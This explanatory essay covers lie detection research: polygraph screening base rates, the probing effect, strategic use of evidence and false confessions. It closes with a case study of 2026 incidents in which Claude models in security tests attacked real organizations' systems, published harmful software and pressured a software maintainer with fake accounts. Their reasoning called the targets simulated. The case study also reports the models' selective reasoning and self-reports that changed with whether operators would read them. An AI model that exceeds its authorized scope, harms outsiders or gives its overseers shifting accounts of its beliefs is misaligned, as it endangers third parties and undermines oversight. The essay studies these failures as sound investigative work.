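With the sensitive setting, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The lenient setting wrongly accuses far fewer people but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

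The same test would do much better with criminal suspects. The National Research Council calculates that if half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the test's setting. Someone who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal cases could therefore easily expect too much of it in screening.

The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that if they used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. The Council also warned that agencies might relax other precautions when people passed, much as the CIA's investigators relaxed about Ames in 1991.

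Investigating 1,606 people could still be worthwhile if it stops a spy whose betrayals would get ten people killed. The Council treats this as a value judgment for elected officials. But while doctors can usually follow up a positive result on an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, no such test exists for spies. An agency would have to examine the finances and contacts of all 1,606 people, and the CIA took more than two years to do this properly for Ames.

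Later research does not seem to have changed the Council's main conclusions. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated its review in 2019 and found that those conclusions still stood and that the quality of the studies had hardly improved. In October 2006, the Department of Energy, whose screening program had prompted much of the debate, stopped testing applicants and employees unless it had a specific reason to, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). That was a policy decision, not new evidence about accuracy, and other agencies kept their programs.

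### What vetting may prevent

A polygraph program can be useful even if the test is inaccurate. Ames said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a test the following year. The Council also thought that screening probably deters some people and leads others to admit things they would have hidden. These benefits depend more on employees' belief in the test than on its accuracy. They can also wear off. Ames said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence.

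Howard's case shows both the value and the limits of admissions. During a polygraph test in 1983, he made admissions that raised doubts about his suitability, and the CIA dismissed him before he could take up a post in Moscow. But the CIA had already told him about its operations in the Soviet Union, and he sold what he knew out of bitterness at losing his job.

Statistics on pre-employment background checks are similarly easy to misread. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their checks without any red flags. Employers had hired the other 12% despite a red flag. These figures cover only people who were hired, so they don't show what share of future fraudsters the checks miss. If a company rejected 50 would-be thieves and hired one with a clean record, its fraud statistics would include only the one it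 hired.

To measure what the checks achieve, researchers would have to follow similar organizations with and without them, or persuade some employers to ignore the results, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to agree to.

Ames, Montes and Madoff are also famous because they escaped detection for so long. We therefore can't use their cases to estimate how often interviews or records fail to expose deception. A spy who breaks down in a first interview rarely becomes the subject of a Senate inquiry, and a fraudster whose forged accounts satisfied every auditor may never have been caught.

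## When does questioning help to detect lies?

Investigators questioned Ames, Montes and Madoff, and all three went on lying for years. Under truth-default theory, interviews can still be useful, but Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanor and to ask questions whose answers they can check or judge for plausibility. Diagnostic questioning uses questions that honest and deceptive people will answer differently, in ways an interviewer can check. Several experiments support it, although some of the most impressive results depend on confessions, and pressure can make innocent people confess.

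### The probing effect

If Helen had asked Mark whether he was sure about the electricity bill, and he had repeated that he paid on Monday, she would have learned nothing new but would probably have believed him more firmly. *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (Levine and McCornack, 2001) describes this pattern in earlier experiments. People judged a speaker more honest after questioning the speaker, or watching someone else do so, but they became no better at telling lies from truths. Their judgments shifted this way whether or not the speaker was lying and whether or not they were already suspicious.

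Many researchers thought that speakers caused the effect by noticing the listener's suspicion and trying harder to look honest. Levine and McCornack tested this by keeping the speakers' behavior constant. They interviewed 17 students about their answers to an attitude questionnaire, and had each student defend two answers they had not given. After each answer, the interviewer asked the student to say a little more. The researchers then picked eight of the students, half of whom were lying, and edited the soundtrack to make four versions of the recording. One version kept the interviewer's neutral request, one replaced it with a friendly remark, one replaced it with an open challenge ("I don't think you really circled that"), and one left it out.

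Each of 337 people watched one version. Those who heard a question judged the speakers more honest than those who didn't. The speakers said and did the same things in all four versions, so their behavior can't explain the difference. The results also didn't fit the theory that questioning makes observers more confident in their judgment and so more trusting. Levine and McCornack suspected that people use a rule of thumb that speakers who face questions are more believable, perhaps because they expect a liar to slip up. One follow-up experiment gave ambiguous results, and another, with 143 people, supported the idea.

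The probing effect may have helped Madoff, whose evasive answers satisfied the SEC staff who questioned him, though a single case can't establish that. The questions in these experiments were also undemanding. A request to "say more" lets a liar elaborate and gives the listener nothing to check. Levine limits the effect to such simple questioning and says strategic questions can improve accuracy.

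### What the listener already knows

Background knowledge helps more than extra questions do. In eight experiments published in 2010, Blair, Levine and Shaw compared observers who knew something about the situation with observers who saw only the speaker. *New Approaches in Deception Detection II* (Masip and Herrero, 2015) reports that observers with background knowledge were right 75% of the time, while those without it were right 57% of the time, close to the usual 54%.

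Blair and colleagues distinguish several kinds of knowledge that can help a listener detect lies. A listener may know a fact that contradicts the speaker, or know what people normally do in the speaker's situation. Other information is useful only in a particular case. For example, if money regularly disappears from a company except when one employee is on vacation, a manager has reason to look more closely at that employee's denials.

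Most of the improvement was in detecting lies. Observers without background knowledge correctly judged 63% of the truths and 52% of the lies, while those with it correctly judged 74% and 75%. The better-informed observers were therefore 2.9 times as likely to disbelieve a lie as a truth, compared with 1.4 times for the others. That is still not enough to justify an accusation where lies are rare. If 5% of statements were lies, only about 13% of the statements that the better-informed observers disbelieved would be lies.

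The researchers also supplied the background information, so the experiments show how well people can detect lies when they have useful knowledge, but not how often they have it. In a 2001 study, students could use what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015).

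### Checking a story against the facts or against itself

A listener can check the content of a story for correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is agreement between the story and what the listener knows from elsewhere. Coherence is agreement between the parts of the story, between one telling and the next, or between two people's versions. Mark's answer about the bill was coherent, and the problem appeared only when Helen compared it with the supplier's letter.

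Blair, Torsten Reimer and Levine argued in 2018 that checking a statement against known facts (correspondence) is a better guide to lies than checking whether it is consistent with itself (coherence). One reason is that liars work hard to keep their stories consistent. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall interviewed people repeatedly and found that liars were about as consistent as truth tellers. They proposed that liars try to repeat the same story, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and make small mistakes. An interviewer who treats every discrepancy as a lie will therefore accuse honest people too.

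Liars find it harder to repeat their answers when they don't expect a second interview. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 24 people committed a mock crime and then claimed to have spent the time on innocent tasks, which another 24 people had really done. Interviewers asked everyone 16 questions, some about minor details such as the number of chairs in a room, and demanded quick answers. A week later, without warning, the participants had to answer the same questions again.

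A statistical analysis classified 69% of the participants correctly by the consistency of their answers, 87% by the number of evasive answers such as "I don't remember", and 94% by both measures together. The interviewers were right only 54% of the time. Each had conducted just one of a suspect's two interviews and so could not compare the answers. When students later read both transcripts side by side, they were right about 75% of the time, even without advice on what to look for, and police officers showed the same pattern. Coherence can therefore be useful if the interviewer makes it hard to maintain and somebody compares the records.

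Evasive answers may be less revealing outside the laboratory. The innocent participants had done the tasks only a week before the second interview, whereas an innocent suspect in a real case may have forgotten what they did on a Tuesday evening two months earlier.

### Questions a liar has not prepared for

Two people who plan an alibi together will agree on the obvious details, such as which film they saw, but are less likely to have agreed on who sat on the left. Vrij and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 with 20 pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and 20 pairs who had committed a mock theft. Every pair claimed to have been at lunch and had ten minutes to prepare. The guilty pairs agreed with each other as much as the innocent ones when they answered questions they could have expected. But when the researchers asked everyone to draw the restaurant, the innocent pairs' drawings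 matched better. Using the degree of agreement, the researchers correctly classified 80% of the innocent participants and 75% of the guilty.

Vrij has also tried to make lying harder without giving the listener anything to compare. In a 2008 experiment, police officers watched recordings of suspects telling their stories. The officers were right 58% of the time when suspects told their stories backwards, compared with 46% when they told them in the normal order. The difference was statistically significant, but getting an answer that can be checked seems to help an interviewer much more than making a liar more flustered.

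#### Interviews at airports

Ormerod and Dando (2015) tested unpredictable questions on airline passengers in *Finding a needle in a haystack*. Their slides for a workshop that year explain the method. A security agent starts a friendly conversation and notes how the passenger normally talks. The agent then asks an open question the passenger is unlikely to have expected, and follows it with one that tests the answer. After three rounds, the agent decides whether to let the passenger go. In *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, Bower gives the example of someone who claims to have studied at Oxford. An agent could ask how to get from the train station to the university by public transport, which a former student should find easy to answer.

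The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at European airports to two weeks of training in the method. The other agents kept to their usual interviews, in which they asked scripted questions and looked for nervousness and other suspicious behavior. Both kinds of interview took about three minutes. The researchers also recruited 204 mock passengers and gave them false backgrounds and a week to prepare. Each was paid about $95, or twice that if they fooled the agent. Trained agents detected 66% of the mock passengers they interviewed, while the others detected about 5%.

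With either method, agents flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers, but there were 1,000 genuine passengers for every mock one. If the trained agents flagged 0.5% of genuine passengers, a flag would be 132 times as common among mock passengers as among genuine ones, which is far better than anything in the experiments on demeanor. Even so, only about 12% of the flagged passengers would be mock ones. If one passenger in a million were planning an attack and the method worked equally well on attackers, about one flagged passenger in 7,600 would be an attacker.

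The trial is good evidence for the whole method but does not show which part worked. Trained agents also watched for changes in behavior, and Ormerod gives these much of the credit. He told the University of Sussex that "how someone's behaviour changes during questioning" reveals deception. Levine would credit the passengers' answers. The psychologist Mark Frank points out that the researchers had only audio recordings of the interviews, so they couldn't establish whether nonverbal behavior played a part. He also notes that the mock passengers had no reason to fear arrest. Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

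### The strategic use of evidence

The airport agents had no evidence about the passengers. Police and auditors often have some evidence before an interview and have to decide when to reveal it. Some police manuals recommend presenting it at the start to frighten the suspect into confessing. Granhag, Strömwall and Maria Hartwig developed the opposite approach, the strategic use of evidence.

Suppose £600 disappears from a locked office one Tuesday evening. The lock recorded that two employees, Nina and Paul, opened the door with their cards after five o'clock. Nina went in to fetch her phone charger, and Paul took the money. Neither knows that the lock keeps a record. Before questioning them separately, the interviewer finds the record and thinks of innocent explanations for it, such as a borrowed card.

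| Step | Interviewer | Nina (innocent) | Paul (guilty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | Asks what they did after five, without mentioning the record | Says she fetched her charger from the office | Says he worked at his desk and went home |
| Indirect questions | Asks which rooms they entered and whether anyone borrowed their card | Names the office and says nobody had her card | Names no other room and says nobody had his card |
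| Commitment | Repeats their account and invites corrections | Confirms it | Confirms it |
| Disclosure | Reveals the record and asks them to explain it | Has already explained it | Has to deny the record or change his story |

If the interviewer had started with the record, Paul could have said that he had gone in for a charger, and his story would have been as believable as Nina's. The indirect questions also stop him from claiming afterwards that a colleague had his card.

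The interviewer can also reveal the evidence gradually. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence* that an interviewer can vary both how strong the source sounds and how specific the information is. The interviewer might first tell Paul only that "we have information" that he was upstairs, then that it concerns the office, and finally that the lock recorded his card at 6:40. Paul then has to contradict either the evidence or, if he changes his story a little each time, his own earlier answers.

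The technique relies on a difference between guilty people, who tend to avoid or deny anything incriminating, and innocent people, who tend to volunteer it because they expect the truth to come out. *True Crimes, False Confessions*, by Kassin and Gudjonsson, describes an experiment by Kassin and Norwick that involved a mock theft of $100. Afterward, 81% of the innocent participants agreed to give up their right to silence and talk to a detective, compared with 36% of the guilty ones.

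A contradiction still doesn't prove that Paul stole the money. He may have gone into the office to read a colleague's personnel file and lied to hide it. Nina might also forget a 30-second visit, and her honest account would then contradict the record. The interviewer has to consider how memorable the visit was and, if possible, find other evidence.

#### How well does it work?

In 2005 Hartwig and colleagues had interviewers reveal the evidence against suspects at either the beginning or the end of the interview. Guilty and innocent suspects faced the same evidence, which was two witnesses and some fingerprints. The 116 observers who watched the recordings were right 43% of the time when the evidence was revealed early and 62% when it was revealed late. Accuracy improved mainly for lies, rising from 41% to 68%.

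The best-known result comes from a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, who trained 41 of 82 police recruits in the technique. Each recruit interviewed one suspect, and half of the suspects had committed a mock crime. Masip and Herrero report that the trained recruits were right 85% of the time and the untrained ones 56%. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and the difference was larger when the interviewer was trained. Trained recruits also treated contradictions as a sign of lying, whereas untrained recruits did not use them reliably.

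With 85% accuracy for both truths and lies, interviewers judge 85% of liars and 15% of truth tellers to be lying, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. That would be inadequate for screening the public, but interviewers use the technique on people they already have some evidence against. If half of those people are guilty, as in the experiment, 85% of the accusations will be correct.

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), which updates an earlier review by Hartwig and colleagues, confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones. Guilty suspects also contradict it more when the interviewer discloses it late or gradually than early. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were signs that small studies had produced inflated results. The review measured contradictions, and an interviewer can still misjudge what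 a contradiction means.

Withholding evidence doesn't seem to do much harm. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), the timing of disclosure had no effect on rapport or how much new information suspects gave. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that overwhelming people with evidence early often leads to unreliable statements and can help liars deceive convincingly.

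Li and colleagues tested whether beginners can learn the technique by having 78 of them each interview a mock suspect about explosives left at a train station. Interviewers without instruction were right 46% of the time. Those who received about 20 minutes of instruction were right 62% of the time, and those who also practiced on two suspects simulated by a language model were right 88% of the time.

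The practice seems to have helped more with recognizing honesty than with catching lies. Interviewers who had practiced judged all 13 of their truthful suspects correctly, compared with six of 13 for those who had only the instruction and three of 13 for those who had neither. The first two groups each caught ten of their 13 liars, and the third caught nine. With such small groups, the advantage of practice over instruction alone fell just short of statistical significance. Li and colleagues also could not show that the practiced group did better because it used the technique more.

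Li and colleagues also barred these suspects from staying silent or answering "no comment", because no interview technique works on someone who says nothing.

### How much depends on confessions?

Two studies that Levine and colleagues published in 2014 reported some of the highest lie-detection accuracy ever found (described in Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). In the first, 33 students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes for correct answers, each with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The researcher left the room for a while, which gave each pair a chance to look at the answer sheet, and four students did.

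An expert interrogator then questioned each student for about four minutes. The interrogator asked how the students had known the answers, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say. The interrogator also threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheaters confessed, no innocent student did, and the interrogator identified everyone correctly. When 136 other students watched the recordings, they were right 93% of the time.

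Five US federal agents conducted the interviews in the second study, each in their own style. Cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 cases, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of those 40, again with no false confessions. Their accuracy in judging whether cheating had occurred ranged from 95% to 100%. Students who watched the recordings were right 94% of the time.

Confessions explain most of this accuracy. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%. The federal agents did a little better, so they must have recognized some cheaters who didn't confess, but there were only six such cases. The studies show that skilled questioners can persuade many students to admit to cheating in a quiz, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same questioners could recognize a cheater who kept denying it.

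This is consistent with Levine's claim that confessions are one of the main ways lies come to light, but it limits how far the figures apply elsewhere. A student who admits to cheating in an experiment risks some embarrassment, while Ames risked life in prison and had no reason to help his examiners. Social Science Space reports a lower figure from Levine's review of the research, in which expert questioning produced accuracy of up to 77%. According to the review, poor questions can also make honest people nervous and uncertain, which observers may mistake for dishonesty.

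Across the two studies, 78 interviews concerned quizzes in which nobody had cheated, and none produced a false confession. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if 4% of innocent people confessed under this kind of questioning, there would be about a 1 in 24 chance of seeing no false confessions in 78 interviews.

### Why a confession needs checking

People can believe a confession by default, as they do other statements. Kassin's experiments with prison inmates showed that investigators do no better than chance at telling true confessions from false ones. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, report that false confessions played a part in 12% of more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the United States. In one case, Medell Banks confessed after several days of interrogation to a crime involving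 his estranged wife's newborn baby, but doctors later established that she could not have been pregnant.

Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments, most of them with American college students, in which researchers knew who was guilty. Some interviewers used accusatorial methods, in which they assumed the suspect was guilty and might reject denials, exaggerate the evidence, or suggest that the offense was understandable. Others used information-gathering methods, in which they relied on rapport and open questions. A third group simply asked whether the person had done it.

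The odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high with accusatorial methods as with information-gathering ones. If 10 of 100 innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33 would confess in an accusatorial one, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 55. Accusatorial methods also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, although that difference could be due to chance.

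The first interrogator in Levine's quiz studies had trained in the Reid technique, the best-known accusatorial method, and played down the seriousness of cheating for money. Catlin and colleagues found more false confessions when interviewers played down an offense than when they gathered information, though they urge caution about this more detailed comparison. The tactic worked on four guilty students in four minutes, but it could lead an innocent suspect to confess falsely after ten hours.

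Kassin and Gudjonsson describe how misreading a suspect's demeanor can lead to an interrogation and a confession. In 1986, investigators in Florida suspected a man named Tom Sawyer of murder because he flushed and seemed embarrassed in his first interview. Sawyer had a social anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat. The investigators interrogated him for 16 hours and got a confession, which a judge later refused to admit as evidence.

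False evidence can also persuade people to confess. In a 1996 experiment, Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. More of them signed a confession when another student falsely claimed to have seen them do it, and some came to believe that they were guilty. Hartwig recommends a different tactic, which is to withhold real evidence.

A detailed confession can be false. After the rape and near-fatal beating of a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed, four of them on videotape. They described the attack in detail, but much of the detail was wrong, and investigators found no physical trace of them at the crime scene. The boys soon withdrew their confessions, saying they had confessed because they expected to go home. Juries convicted them. Thirteen years later, a prisoner named Matias Reyes confessed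 that he had attacked the jogger alone. He knew details that only the attacker was likely to know, and investigators confirmed those details independently. His DNA also matched the samples from the victim.

The boys' confessions had coherence, since they seemed to support one another, but only Reyes's confession corresponded to the facts. Confessions that agree are not necessarily independent, since police may use one to obtain the next. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions and found that 30% of the cases involved more than one false confession to the same crime.

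An investigator can check a confession by looking for accurate details that the suspect could not have learned from the news or the questions. This requires a complete recording of the interview, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the suspect or the interviewer mentioned a detail first. Kassin and Gudjonsson recommend making such recordings mandatory.

The checks also have to be independent of the confession. Experiments that Catlin and colleagues cite show that fingerprint and DNA examiners can be swayed by knowing that a suspect has confessed. A match that results partly from this knowledge then seems to confirm the confession. It is safer to have someone who doesn't know about the confession examine the samples.

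### Investigate first, then interview

Levine advises interviewers never to go into an interview unprepared. An interviewer who has already investigated knows which questions to ask, can understand the answers better, and may have evidence to withhold. The DIA officer who questioned Montes in 1996 had little such knowledge or evidence, and Ames's polygraph examiners in 1991 had not seen what his colleagues had said about his spending.

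Levine recommends that interviewers build rapport and ask open questions that don't suggest an answer. Afterwards, they should check whatever details they can and keep a note of the rest, in case new evidence makes it possible to check those too. Levine regards judging honesty as a continuing process because an answer that seems plausible at first may not seem so later.

Investigating first risks convincing the interviewer of the suspect's guilt before the interview begins. In a 2003 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, interrogators pressed hardest for a confession when they expected guilt but the suspect was innocent. An interviewer can reduce this risk by listing innocent explanations in advance and asking questions that could confirm them.

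Helen could have followed Levine's advice by calling the electricity supplier before she spoke to Mark. After learning that no payment had arrived, she could have asked him when he had paid and from which account before mentioning the call. If his bank had rejected the payment without his knowledge, he could have shown her the failed transfer.

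## What happened when an AI developer believed its model's explanation?

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. In much of their recorded reasoning, the models said the computers were part of a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation at first. Six weeks later, after testing it in several ways, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed.

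### What the models did

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They measure how well a model can hack, so Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block such activity in its public products. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

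| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
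| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognized the company | It stopped by itself |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It reached its limit on text |

### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 21, another developer, OpenAI, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found the first three incidents among 141,006 runs. It managed to contact two of the three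 affected organizations before it published its account on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Staff found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, one of which recorded the January break-in by Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

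Anthropic could have found the incidents much earlier. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most evaluations it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

A transcript includes the responses from outside computers. A model has less control over these than over its own reasoning, much as Ames had less control over his bank's records than over his own story. Anthropic searched for contact with outside systems, so it could find an incident even if the model's reasoning described everything as simulated.

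### The explanation Anthropic accepted

To explain why the incidents happened, Anthropic relied much more on what the models had written. In July, the company said that Claude had believed the systems it found were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the main fault was in how people had set up the tests.

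The explanation was plausible. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, and security tests often include realistic fake companies. Someone who judged the models' reasoning by its content in context, as Levine recommends, could easily have believed the explanation. It was also convenient for Anthropic, because a faulty connection is easier to fix than a model willing to do harm.

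Anthropic did not completely trust the model's explanation in its July account. It reported that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic also wrote that the model had gone too far, whatever it believed. By August 31, Anthropic suspected the models of motivated reasoning and recklessness, but had not yet established whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the targets were real.

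On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its earlier conclusion. The company regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task.

Anthropic's investigators were already looking for misconduct when they read the models' explanations, so their mistake was closer to truth bias than to the truth-default.

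### Would different evidence have changed the model's actions?

Researchers can rerun a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see whether its actions change. This method, called resampling, is like returning Mark to the moment Helen asked about the bill, which she can't do, and seeing whether he would answer differently with the supplier's letter on the table. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

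Anthropic researchers edited the computer output that Mythos 5 had just received so that the internet looked more real or more fake. They did this at two points, once before the model had done anything harmful and once when it was about to commit to its plan. At the second point, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw.

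This is strong evidence against the July explanation, but it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying, because a model can write that a target may be real while treating a simulation as more likely. When the researchers inserted a statement that the computer was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of the target did affect its actions, but only unambiguous evidence changed them. Since the attack could harm strangers, even a modest chance that the target was real should have stopped Mythos 5.

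In another set of reruns, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, which may also have affected how it interpreted new evidence.

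Resampling can support a model's explanation too. Opus 4.7's reasoning described its target as a real company that was taking part in the exercise. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in about 67% of reruns with the record, compared with 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read pages or data. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore behaved as its explanation implied, since it responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real. Its failure was that it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

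These experiments have limits. An edited transcript can't reproduce the original situation perfectly, and a model that restarts in the middle of a transcript has already read its own earlier misbehavior, which may encourage it to continue.

### Could the model have recognized the evidence?

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from other computers during the incident. Each copy saw a single output without the rest of the transcript and had to decide whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't say whether the other 27% were real.

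The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise it unprompted. The original model had also spent hours in an exercise whose instructions ruled out internet access, which gave it a reasonable basis for interpreting the situation differently from the copies.

A good simulation is also supposed to produce realistic outputs. To know how much the outputs should have worried Mythos 5, researchers would have to measure how often fresh copies judge simulated outputs to be real. If the copies did so 70% of the time, a verdict of "real" would be very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If they did so 5% of the time, the ratio would be about 16, and the model would have had good reason to change its mind.

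The comparison is fairer for the unreleased research model, because it had spent a long time considering whether its internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real. The original model had judged 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. When Anthropic reran the whole deliberation, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the runs that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not a fluke.

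The models' guess may have had some basis in their training, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. The company thinks its models may assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Street describes human judgment as similarly reliant on what is usually true. The assumption could be sensible most of the time, but it was a poor reason to risk attacking real people.

### What happened when researchers asked?

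Researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the harmful software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the software. Over the same period, the model received more and more evidence that the internet was real.

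Its answers also depended on who the researchers said would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not see, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead.

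Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. This is probably true of many of them, although a model might revise its estimate when someone challenges it. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The model's explanation could therefore have been wrong and badly reasoned without being a lie in Levine's sense.

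A more specific question worked better on Opus 4.7. When researchers asked whether it was authorized to enter the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission. This is close to diagnostic questioning, because a model with permission could have named who granted it.

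The research model's answers were even more forthcoming. Researchers pointed out that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. All its answers admitted at least some bias, 60% admitted it fully, and 28% went further and concluded that the internet was real. So questioning a model about its reasoning can produce a correct admission. However, the question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner might have admitted to a bias it didn't have. The admission is credible mainly because the fresh copies had interpreted the same evidence differently.

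Even the model's stated good intentions did not reliably predict its actions. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or after limiting what it would do.

### Reading the model's internal states

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not put into words. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal numerical states into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compared the internal states with those that usually come before particular words. It detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6%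 of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in similar control text.

These results are suggestive at most, because the autoencoder's output can be fabricated and the second tool found only a small difference. Anthropic also considers them inconclusive on their own.

More surprisingly, Anthropic still trusts the models' reasoning and answers more than resampling or internal readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That experience justifies caution about the newer methods, but it doesn't make a model's account of itself more truthful. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 largely because the other checks conflicted with the model's own account.

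### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the research model, the most recent of the three it had investigated. The model had recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. In September, Anthropic reported that when researchers reran the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

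This model's reasoning about whether its target was real still had a large effect on what it did next. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's details with obviously fictional ones, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. An investigator would therefore have been wrong to ignore that reasoning.

It is hard to say how lucky Anthropic was. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it had instead become committed to its course of action, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

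The tests also made matters worse, as the July account had argued. When researchers gave the research model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it.

### A second investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, this time with internet access it had allowed on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world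 harm.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment.

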